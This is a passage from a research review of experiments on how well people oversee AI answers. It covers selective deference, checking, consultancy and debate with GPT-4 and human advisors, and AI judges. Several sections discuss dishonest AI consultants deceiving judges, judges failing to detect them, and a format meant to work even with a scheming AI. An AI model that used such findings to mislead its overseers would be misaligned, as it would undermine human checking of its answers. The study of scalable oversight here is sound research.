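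Independence is the most doubtful assumption. On the safety questions that Shi and colleagues studied, cases where people were right and the model was wrong occurred a little under 60% as often as independence would predict. The same shortfall on MMLU would reduce the predicted score from 75.6% to about 68%, leaving nearly 8 points to explain.

Either checking or better prompting could explain those points. Bowman and colleagues report that simple strategies, such as asking for each step of the reasoning, seemed to make the model argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when asked directly. A person who gets a better answer this way and copies it has improved the model's performance without verifying anything. If participants could get answers as good as the best-of-20 version's, selective deference would bring their accuracy to about 74%, even with the overlap in errors.

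### The data that would settle it

To measure selective deference on MMLU, researchers would need the model's answer to each question and each participant's answer to the same question before getting help. They could then calculate the share of questions that participants got right on their own and the model got wrong.

Even the complete files from the 2022 experiment lack this information. Bowman and colleagues used separate sets of questions for the aided and unaided conditions, so no participant answered the same question both ways. Their paper links to no public dataset, so Recchia and colleagues had to ask for the transcripts. The transcripts contain the model's replies to participants, but those replies depend on what each person asked, so they don't show what the model would have answered by itself.

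The existing transcripts could support a better test than the turn counts. Since all four people answered the same questions, a researcher could compare those who were right with those who were wrong on each question, which would control for difficulty shared by everyone. If the link between long conversations and errors disappeared, difficulty would be the likely cause. If it remained, selective deference would be only one explanation, since the people who talked longest might have received the worst replies. The conversations with no messages would be more informative, because any right answer there was reached without the model's help.

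Chang and colleagues' public dataset has most of what the 2022 data lack. It covers 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. In one condition, people answered each question alone and then again with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a person involved.

With help, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Selective deference predicts almost the same figures, so they don't by themselves show good judgment. According to Riedl and Weidmann, people working alone were right on 55.5% of questions, and the two models averaged about 55%. Someone who copied the models whenever they didn't know the answer would correct about 55% of their wrong answers. They would keep every answer they knew and lose only some lucky guesses, which make up about 12%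 of their right answers. This calculation again assumes independent errors.

The answers to individual questions are more informative. Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone. On these, people working with the model scored 4.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by deferring to whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Selective deference to the model's standard answers can't easily produce that gain.

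But people may have copied answers that the model gave only in conversation. Chang and colleagues examined cases where the model alone was right less than 10% of the time, yet the person working with it chose the right answer. In 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama, the model gave the right answer at some point, so the person could have deferred to it. In the rest, people must have known the answer, worked it out or guessed. These data are therefore good evidence that conversation adds something beyond selective deference to a fixed answer, but they don't show how much of that is checking.

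### Why QuALITY may be different

Recchia and colleagues argue that selective deference would not have been useful on QuALITY, because people could not know what happened in a story they had no time to read. This is plausible, though people working alone scored 48.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they presumably learned something by skimming or ruled out unlikely options. With the model available, they had to divide the same five minutes between skimming and chatting, so they probably brought less knowledge of their own to each answer than when they worked alone.

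That leaves the gain on QuALITY unexplained. Checking is a more likely explanation here than on MMLU, because participants had access to the source text. They reported asking the model for quotations and searching the story for these or for distinctive words in its replies. The instructions had recommended searching for quotations, so these reports are weaker evidence than if participants had thought of it themselves. But a person can use this method to catch a false claim even if they know nothing about the story.

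One of the randomly chosen transcripts seems to show a participant judging a reply on its content. The question was what a space-patrol captain had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace, and one wrong option included a mugging. When the participant asked whether the captain ever got mugged, the model said yes but then described his revenge on a pirate. The participant still answered the question correctly.

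If four people copy the same wrong answers from a model, a vote among them won't remove those errors. On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people worked alone but by only 2.6 when they used the model, so their remaining errors had become more alike. On QuALITY, voting raised the accuracy of people using the model by 9.2 points. They seem to have made different mistakes, which is evidence against wholesale copying of one shared answer. This evidence is modest because it comes from 100 questions per condition, and people could have received different wrong answers from the model by asking it different questions.

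The turn counts are less useful for explaining the difference between the tasks. In the QuALITY replication, each extra message was associated with 13% lower odds of a correct answer, almost as large a drop as the 15% on MMLU. The QuALITY result was not statistically significant, partly because the number of messages varied much less (a standard deviation of about 1, compared with more than 3 on MMLU). The evidence for a contrast between the tasks therefore comes mainly from the original data, where the QuALITY conversations varied more in length and the relationship was essentially zero. Even there, the time limit may have cut short the conversations on hard questions that would otherwise have been longest.

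Better prompting remains a rival explanation on QuALITY as well. Asking for a quotation may lead the model to a more accurate answer, even if the person never looks for the quotation in the story. One participant wrote that such requests might "influence it to write answers with more basis in the text". Researchers could separate the effect of prompting from that of verification by logging searches of the story, or by inserting invented quotations into some replies and recording how often people reject them.

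## Two experiments designed to remove prior knowledge

The 2022 data do not show how many of the extra right answers came from things people already knew. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on questions that people without specialist training could hardly answer alone. In the chat experiment (Study 1 in their paper), people questioned an AI. In the research experiment (Study 2), they read an AI's answer and then looked for evidence online. Both used questions from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers.

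When people know almost nothing in advance, selective deference gains them very little. If they still beat the AI, the advantage must come from something other than selective deference.

### The chat experiment

Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one from each subject. The AI was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand and gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. They told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

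For each question, people stated how likely they thought each option was, chatted with the AI for as long as they liked, and then revised their probabilities. They could not use the internet. The instructions recommended the cross-examination tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had described. People spent about seven minutes on a typical question.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
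| People after the chat | 71% |
| AI, asked directly | 75% |

The chat helped people a good deal, but they were still significantly less accurate than the AI (*p* = .007). They chose the right option on 72 of the 192 questions the AI got wrong, but the published accuracy implies that they chose the wrong option on about 103 of the 576 questions it got right.

An unaided score of 55% corresponds to knowing 10% of the answers and guessing the rest. Someone who kept the answers they knew and copied the AI on everything else would have scored about 77.5% if their knowledge were independent of its errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants used this strategy rarely or badly. People who sent no messages or only one were more often right in the 2022 MMLU transcripts, but not here.

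Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. The incentive had no significant effect on their answers.

### Arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each option. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

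People who read the arguments moved less towards the AI's original answer. They were also more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong (*p* < .001), although this comparison was unplanned. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement from before to after the chat.

If the arguments had only made people less deferential, accuracy should have fallen, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. A rough reconstruction shows what may have happened instead. For a simple comparison of two groups of 96 to give *p* < .001, with 72 right verdicts in total, the split must be at least as uneven as 24 and 48. Combining that split with each group's overall accuracy, and using an unaided score of 55% for both, gives these illustrative values for the overseer tree:

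| | *R* | *W* | Youden's index | Checking (*v*) | Deferring (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the arguments | 84% | 25% | 0.09 | About 0 | 0.64 |
| With the arguments | 81% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

According to these figures, the arguments reduced deference and also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each value of *v* could easily be off by 0.14 in either direction, and the reconstruction starts from a result that the researchers noticed only after looking at the data. A planned test also counts against the reconstruction, because the arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

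Other experiments have found more of a trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using either a one-sided explanation or explanations for and against. Seeing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Under the tree, these averages imply that *d* fell from 0.67 to 0.24 while Youden's index rose only from 0.22 to 0.29, so most of the change was reduced deference. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when weaker AI models were the judges.

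Showing people two answers can also help mainly where the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The number of options may explain part of the contrast with Recchia and colleagues' results. Their questions had only two options, so one of the arguments was always for the right answer. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions had more than two options or no listed options, and both of the AI's suggestions could be wrong.

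However, people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group was more confident in an AI that was usually right. A study that judged oversight by calibration alone would therefore have favoured the group that deferred more.

### Applying the overseer tree

Pooling both groups gives a firmer estimate because the number of correct verdicts on wrong AI answers is published, though this estimate is also only an illustration.

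The 72 right verdicts on 192 questions give *W* = 0.375. Overall accuracy is 0.75*R* + 0.25*W*, so an accuracy of 0.71 implies that *R* is about 0.82. With *U* = 0.55, the equations give *k* = 0.10, *v* = 0.11 and *d* = 0.56. As shares of all questions, these become:

| Route | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Knowing | 10% |
| Checking | 10% |
| Deferring | 45% |
| Guessing | 36% |

The value of *v* means that people successfully checked about 11% of the answers they didn't already know. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.22, which is too narrow because it treats all 768 answers as independent, even though each person gave four of them and several people saw each question. The data are compatible with anything from no successful checking to about one success for every five unknown answers.

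The scoring rule is also a problem. Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the person gave the correct option a probability above 50%, so anyone who left the slider at 50% was marked wrong. The tree assumes people who have no idea are right half the time. If one in ten of these guessers stayed at 50% before the chat, an unaided score of 55% would mean people knew 18% of the answers instead of 10%. The estimate of *v* would then fall to 0.02 if nobody stayed at 50% after the chat, or to 0.06 if one in ten guessers still did.

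Overlapping errors would move the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose unaided accuracy was 57% on the questions the AI got right and 49% on those it got wrong, which still averages 55%. Correcting the equations for overlap would then give *v* = 0.18. An eight-point difference in unaided accuracy therefore affects the estimate almost as much as sampling error does.

"Knowing" also overstates how much people knew about these questions. Even when they said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. Many probably had a weak hunch, which the tree can represent only as a mixture of certain knowledge and pure guesswork.

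### What happened in the 72 conversations

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong, along with the participants' notes. Their reading differs sharply from the tree's account of the same verdicts:

| How the person reached the right answer | Tree's estimate | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Already knew it | 19 | 1 |
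| Tested or combined what the AI told them | 19 | 40 |
| Guessed, or learned nothing useful | 34 | 6 |
| The AI supported the right answer in the chat | No branch | 20 |
| Seemingly chose an option by mistake, or asked an outside source | No branch | 5 |

In the 20 conversations where the AI supported the right answer, it had answered wrongly when the researchers first questioned it. The participant's wording may have caused the change, or it may have been chance, since the model did not always give the same answer to the same question. Either way, the participant could be right just by believing the AI. The calculation still counts these correct answers as right verdicts on wrong advice, which raises *W* and makes deference look like checking.

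Leaving out the 20 conversations lowers *W* to 52 out of 172, or 0.30, and *v* to about 0.03. That correction is probably too harsh, because the AI must also sometimes have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and people who followed it then would have lowered *R*. If 20 of their errors arose this way, leaving those out too would bring *v* back up to about 0.06.

The 40 conversations in which people tested or combined information are much harder to reconcile with a low rate of checking. In these, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. Forty is more than twice the tree's estimate of the number of successful checks.

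Both figures could be correct if the tests were unreliable, since the equations give the same result for many poor tests as for a few good ones. Suppose people tested 36% of the answers they didn't know, and their tests were right 65% of the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, they would succeed about 40 times and fail about 22 times. They would also reject about 65 right answers, and the equations would still give 0.11.

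If this explanation is right, similar questioning should appear in many of the conversations that ended badly. That is easy to check, but Recchia and colleagues analysed only the successes. A contradiction in what the AI says is a good reason to doubt it, but a model can also contradict itself when its answer is right. On a question with two options, a person who comes to doubt one answer may choose the other without learning anything that supports it.

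Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a more capable model, which could be consistently wrong or deceive people competently. Their most successful participant had unusually long conversations. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate that person's approach on 72 new questions, accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%. They attribute the gain mainly to the extra steps, which gave the model more chances to correct itself.

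### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the chat experiment could check the AI's statements only against its other statements, while those in the research experiment had independent sources and much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, a hiring platform, and each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The researchers had reworded the law and medical questions so that a search would not return the original question with its answer.

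People first estimated how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, which they recorded on video, they gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Because its answers could not change in conversation, this design avoids the problem of the 20 conversations. An answer of exactly 50% now counted as half right, which also suits the guessing assumption better.

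About half the participants also received a list of six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to test its own answer. For one Lojban translation, GPT-4 had argued that the verb *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its suggestions included looking up the exact meaning of each word. In one recording, a participant searched for the two words and opened a dictionary page for *krixa*, which directly tests the claim.

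The suggestions did not help overall:

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73% | 74% | .19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | .027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | .54 |

The estimates are precise enough to make an average benefit of more than about 1 percentage point unlikely. The quality of the suggestions may partly explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Recchia and colleagues report that, on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The figure was 55% for suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

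The researchers changed the instructions and pay between the waves. Participants in both waves earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second could also earn $15 for each right answer. In the first wave, people who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in the AI's answer. In the second, people could stop early or go past 20 minutes, though few went past.

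The evidence that the bonus removed the harm done by the suggestions is weak, because the difference between the two waves could be due to chance. In the first wave, people with suggestions gained 0.27 less confidence in the right answer than people without them, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). In the second wave, they gained 0.02 more. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time.

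### More confident, right or wrong

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups and both waves, including the wave that paid for right answers.

The published regression results allow an estimate of the total change, from before people saw the AI's answer to the end of their research. The table converts the average change in log-odds into the final confidence of someone who started at 50%:

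| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat experiment | 82% | 69% |
| Research experiment, without suggestions | 88% | 78% |
| Research experiment, with suggestions | 85% | 78% |

People did respond to whether the AI was right, but the gap in log-odds between right and wrong answers was 0.71 in the chat experiment and 0.72 for people who did research without suggestions. People who had twenty minutes with a search engine were therefore more confident in the AI whether it was right or wrong, while the gap stayed about the same. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and participants, and GPT-4's written reasoning may have made its mistakes harder to see.

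The suggestions narrowed the gap by making people less confident in right answers without affecting their confidence in wrong ones. In the tree, if people had simply deferred less, their confidence in both would have fallen.

Participants' summaries help explain why confidence rose, since many treated the absence of a contradiction as support. One, who had grown more confident in a wrong medical answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another had followed GPT-4's suggestions and found that everything agreed with its answer.

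Finding no contradiction should raise confidence in the AI only slightly if the search was unlikely to reveal one. Suppose a search finds nothing against the AI 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who starts 75% confident in the AI should be only 77% confident after finding nothing. Looking up the AI's supporting claims has the same weakness, because an argument can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion.

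Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. People certainly misjudged the weight of what they found, because with proper weighting their log-odds on wrong answers would have fallen on average, however much they trusted the AI beforehand. But misleading sources could cause the same rise in an unbiased reader who didn't know they were misleading. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some people study the same sources before seeing the AI's answer.

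Sources may mislead the people who check them. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles without AI. In one, people rated a false article, searched online and rated it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. In a later experiment that recorded search results, the increase in belief in false articles was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information.

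Searching does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people became more sceptical of misleading videos after searching the internet. But they had rated the videos low at the start, so their searches moved them further in the direction they already leaned, as happened with Recchia and colleagues' participants.

### Attempting a check and succeeding at one

Nearly everyone in the research experiment tried to check the AI, because the researchers paid them to. If they still often accepted wrong answers, the overseer tree would classify much of their behaviour as deference, as it did for the conference organiser whose checks rarely found a conflict.

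The average accuracy of 74% doesn't show how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%, with a Youden's index of 0. Someone who accepted 90% of the right answers and rejected 26% of the wrong ones would have scored 74%, with an index of 0.16. Someone who accepted 80% of the right answers and rejected 56% of the wrong ones would also have scored 74%, but with an index of 0.36.

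Among people who received no suggestions, the standard deviation of scores was only 4 percentage points. If each person had an independent 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests that people tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. Following the same AI would have this effect, but so would a mix of very easy and very hard questions.

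Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the AI's answer. Another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of those 106.

At least some people could therefore succeed through research alone. In the tree, 73% corresponds to working out 46% of the answers and guessing the rest. People who could do that, and who copied GPT-4 whenever their research failed, would have scored about 87% if their failures were unrelated to its mistakes, and about 82% if the errors overlapped as much as Shi and colleagues found between people and AI. The people who had both the AI's answer and the internet scored well below both figures.

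People who saw GPT-4's answer first may have looked for support for it instead of working out their own. But the 87% figure is based on the assumption that research either settles a question or reveals nothing. If research usually produced only weak evidence, people would rarely have had good reason to overrule an AI that was right 75% of the time, and their best possible score would have been close to the AI's own.

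The ten-person group is also too small for a firm comparison, since its average could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Recchia and colleagues also recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random. They then trained a GPT-4o model on 72 records of research by the group's top two performers, but the model's simulated research did not lead to better answers than asking GPT-4o directly.

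*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a medical study of computerised advice, describes a similar result in earlier research, where people accepted wrong advice even though they had opened enough information to show it was wrong. It calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". It also notes that people who verified more usually made fewer of these errors. A record of what an overseer opened is therefore useful evidence that they tried to check, but it can't show that the check succeeded.

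Measuring how often people try to check an AI's answers is only informative if they are free not to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded web searches separately for right and wrong AI answers. With one type of uncertainty display, it reports an average of 0.34 searches when the AI was wrong and 0.16 when it was right. People were directing their effort towards the answers that needed it, which Recchia and colleagues could not have detected because their research period was fixed.

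An overseer can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, so they could often tell which ratings were wrong. Yet they revised their own ratings at similar rates, 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. This isn't necessarily a failure, because it is reasonable for experts to keep their own rating when the AI's is wrong. But anyone looking only at the final ratings would have missed most of the experts' ability to spot errors.

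## Debate and consultancy on stories the judge cannot read

Recchia and colleagues kept prior knowledge low by choosing subjects that few people have studied. Two years earlier, Michael and colleagues had removed it almost completely by asking about invented stories that only the advisors could read. Without prior knowledge, a judge can only check the advisors' claims, defer to the advisors or guess.

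### The 2023 experiment

The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, the reading-comprehension benchmark that Bowman and colleagues had also used. Most people given only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone given unlimited time got them right. Michael and colleagues kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely be enough to answer them. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

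Nineteen people took turns as advisors and judges, including twelve undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The software highlighted any words copied exactly from the story, so judges knew that a quotation was genuine, though not whether it was representative.

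Judges gave a probability for each answer before the advisors wrote anything and again after every round. In 91% of debates their starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the advisor, but all the judges were human. The last column below is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| Advisors | Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
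| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.69 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.61 |

With human advisors, debate beat consultancy (*p* = .04). The researchers did not assign the formats fully at random, because they introduced consultancy months after the first debates, when the pool of participants had changed. The result was still just significant after adjusting for differences between judges (*p* = .049). With GPT-4 as the advisor, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

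Judges in consultancies gave worse probability estimates than their 74% accuracy suggests. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who immediately said 50% and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates. The consultancy score was low partly because of the penalty for extra rounds and partly because judges were often confident in wrong answers.

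### Why deference cancels out

As the overseer tree implied, deference has no effect on accuracy when the consultant is right half the time. Accuracy is then (*R* + *W*)/2, and blanket acceptance raises *R* by as much as it lowers *W*. Youden's index is therefore twice the accuracy minus 1.

Three imaginary judges illustrate this. None knows any answers in advance, and each successfully checks 48% of the consultant's answers. They differ only in how they treat the other 52%.

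| Unchecked answers | *R* | *W* | Accuracy, consultant right 50% of the time | Accuracy, consultant right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 100% | 48% | 74% | 94% |
| Tosses a coin | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Rejects all | 48% | 100% | 74% | 54% |

Accuracy in a balanced consultancy is therefore better evidence of checking than accuracy in a typical assistance study, where deferring to a good model raises the score. But the 74% doesn't show how often judges deferred without separate values of *R* and *W*.

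### Splitting up the consultancy verdicts

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges were wrong in 25 of the 96 human consultancies. If half the consultants were honest, about 19 of these mistakes involved a dishonest consultant and 6 an honest one. Judges would then have accepted about 42 of 48 right answers (*R* = 87.5%) and rejected about 29 of 48 wrong ones (*W* = 60.4%).

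Assuming that judges knew nothing in advance, the processing tree for overseers divides the verdicts like this:

| Route | Share of consultancies |
|---|---|
| Checking | 48% |
| Deferring | 27% |
| Guessing | 25% |

This is a rough illustration. The shares for checking and deferring each have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, even if every session is independent. The researchers assigned answers at random, so the split may not have been exactly even, which could move the shares by about another 5 points.

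It is also an assumption that the judges knew nothing in advance. Their starting probabilities support it, but a person can say "50%" and still have a useful hunch. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who saw only the question and the two options chose correctly 60% of the time, perhaps because the wording of the options gave something away. If the same were true in the 2023 experiment, knowing would account for 20% of the consultancy verdicts and checking for only 28%, while the share for deferring would not change. However, the 60% comes from only 24 questions, and Michael and colleagues had selected theirs more strictly.

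In the GPT-4 consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one. The tree's deference rate *d* is then about −0.33, which suggests that judges were suspicious of the consultant. The 13-point difference could be chance, since each rate comes from about 38 sessions. But Michael and colleagues plausibly suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, and that a judge who caught it in a lie knew it was arguing for the wrong answer. When it was honest, there was no lie to catch, so some doubt remained.

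This also explains how the index could be higher with GPT-4 (0.61) than with human consultants (0.48), even though the judges came from the same pool. The index depends on both how well the advisor hides the truth and how well the judge looks for it. The GPT-4 tested was a 2023 model that was poor at deception, so judges may do worse against later models.

### Deference or failed checks?

Some of the 27% may be failed checks rather than deference. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions where participants shared tactics. Judges recommended asking the consultant to extend a quotation by line number, choosing unexplored parts of the story at random, and arguing for the other answer to see whether the consultant could disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned to reply that the text contained no such evidence, or to appear cooperative.

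Khan and colleagues had 21 people judge arguments by GPT-4-Turbo, and these judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Both research teams read the sessions that ended in wrong verdicts and recorded the causes, allowing several per session. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts with each cause, and a dash means the researchers did not report that category.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy, 2023 | Consultancy, 2024 | Debate, 2023 | Debate, 2024 |
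|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Judge accepted an answer with no plausible evidence | – | 14% | – | – |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Honest advisor used evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 24% | 3% | 29% | 5% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | – | 13% | – |
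| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | – | 8% | – |

Missing evidence was a far more common cause than blind trust. A judge who sees no evidence against the consultant cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In many of the cases the tree counts as deferring, the judge therefore probably tried to check and failed, as in the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

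The 14% in the second row is only a minimum for deference, because it counts judges who went along with an answer that had no plausible support but leaves out those who accepted a plausible argument without testing it. Khan and colleagues also ran some consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript. In those sessions, a failure to get evidence was due to GPT-4-Turbo's questioning, not the judge's.

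A more persuasive consultant can make people accept more answers, whether or not they are true. Khan and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which human judges found much less convincing. The gap between judges' accuracy with honest consultants and with dishonest ones, *R* − *W*, shrank. In the tree, this gap equals the share of all answers on which people defer. The weaker models were also worse debaters, and human judges were less accurate in their debates than in GPT-4-Turbo's.

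### What counts as checking in a debate

Debate has no single advisor for the judge to follow, so the tree doesn't apply directly. A researcher could label one debater the advisor at random, but then *R* and *W* would both equal the overall accuracy on average, and the tree would show no deference however the judge decided.

A judge who ignores the quotations and votes for whichever debater writes more convincingly would score 84% if the honest debater were the more convincing one in 84% of debates. The index would then be 0.68, and all of it would count as checking in the tree.

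Truth may well be easier to argue for than falsehood, since Khan and colleagues found, in a tournament between AI debaters with an AI judge, that the same debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer. This advantage may come from evidence rather than style, because an honest debater has better quotations to choose from. To know whether judges respond to the evidence or only to the confidence it gives the speaker, researchers would have to look at how judges decide.

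The coded mistakes give some support to the first possibility. Michael and colleagues cited superficial behaviour in 3 of the 24 wrong debate verdicts and rhetoric in 2. In 11, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and Khan and colleagues found the same problem in two-thirds of their wrong debate verdicts. We would expect this if judges generally followed the evidence put before them. But a debater with poor evidence also tends to sound less convincing. Neither team coded the correct verdicts, so the table leaves out any judge who followed the better speaker and happened to be right.

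When Khan and colleagues surveyed judges during the project, 81% of the 16 who answered said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. People are not always accurate about how they reach decisions, but this answer fits the coded mistakes.

Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though human debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and human consultants revealed 5.8%, so debate's advantage can't be explained by judges seeing more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent cannot refute it, so the debater needs less evidence to support it.

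A judge who reasons this way is relying on the opponent to check the claims. The verdict still depends on whether the claims are true, but only if the opponent notices and challenges false ones. In 5 of the 24 mistakes, the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side. In a third of the mistakes, judges limited this check themselves by stopping after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to answer their final reasoning.

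Letting judges ask questions seems to matter less. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. If judges were verifying answers, they could apparently do so from the arguments and quotations alone.

### AI judges and one-sided arguments

Researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of a human judge because it is cheaper and can judge thousands of sessions, but the results may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate improved human accuracy but had mixed effects on AI judges.

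In experiments by Khan and colleagues, one-sided arguments affected an AI judge much more than they affected people. When GPT-4-Turbo was both advisor and judge, the judge's accuracy was 76% in debate, 54% in consultancy, and 48% when it saw only the question and options. The judge could not read the story, so it differed from the advisors in information rather than ability.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. For example, a judge that agrees 90% of the time and scores 54% must accept 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Such a judge has an index of 0.08, and the tree classifies 80% of its verdicts as deference.

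Khan and colleagues made advisors more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The consultant is right half the time, so a judge that agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, would gain as many correct answers as it lost. The fall in accuracy therefore means that the judge became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mainly improved arguments for wrong ones.

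They also varied what the AI judge could see. It did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. So on these questions, free-form argument helped the wrong side on balance. A judge that sees only quotations can't be misled by a confident explanation of them, though a misleading selection can still fool it.

Arnesen and colleagues separated several possible reasons for debate's advantage on the same kind of question. They first trained a GPT-4-Turbo judge on past human verdicts, partly to stop it favouring consultants. They then compared four formats:

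| Format | What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case in a separate session, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to respond | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came from considering both cases, and the other two came from the full debate format, in which debaters could respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions, and the judge was as accurate after one round of debate as after two. This judge may have been comparing the strength of the two cases rather than following a refutation step by step. Human judges might use refutations more, but the human experiments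 of 2023 and 2024 have no matching comparison of the four formats.

### When the consultant chooses its answer

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) introduced the format of that name, in which an AI chooses which answer to defend. Roger argues that this can work even if the AI might be scheming, provided developers train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can.

Kenton and colleagues tested the format with AI judges on three kinds of task. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text-only questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions with images. Judges were highly accurate when the consultant was right but did badly when it was wrong.

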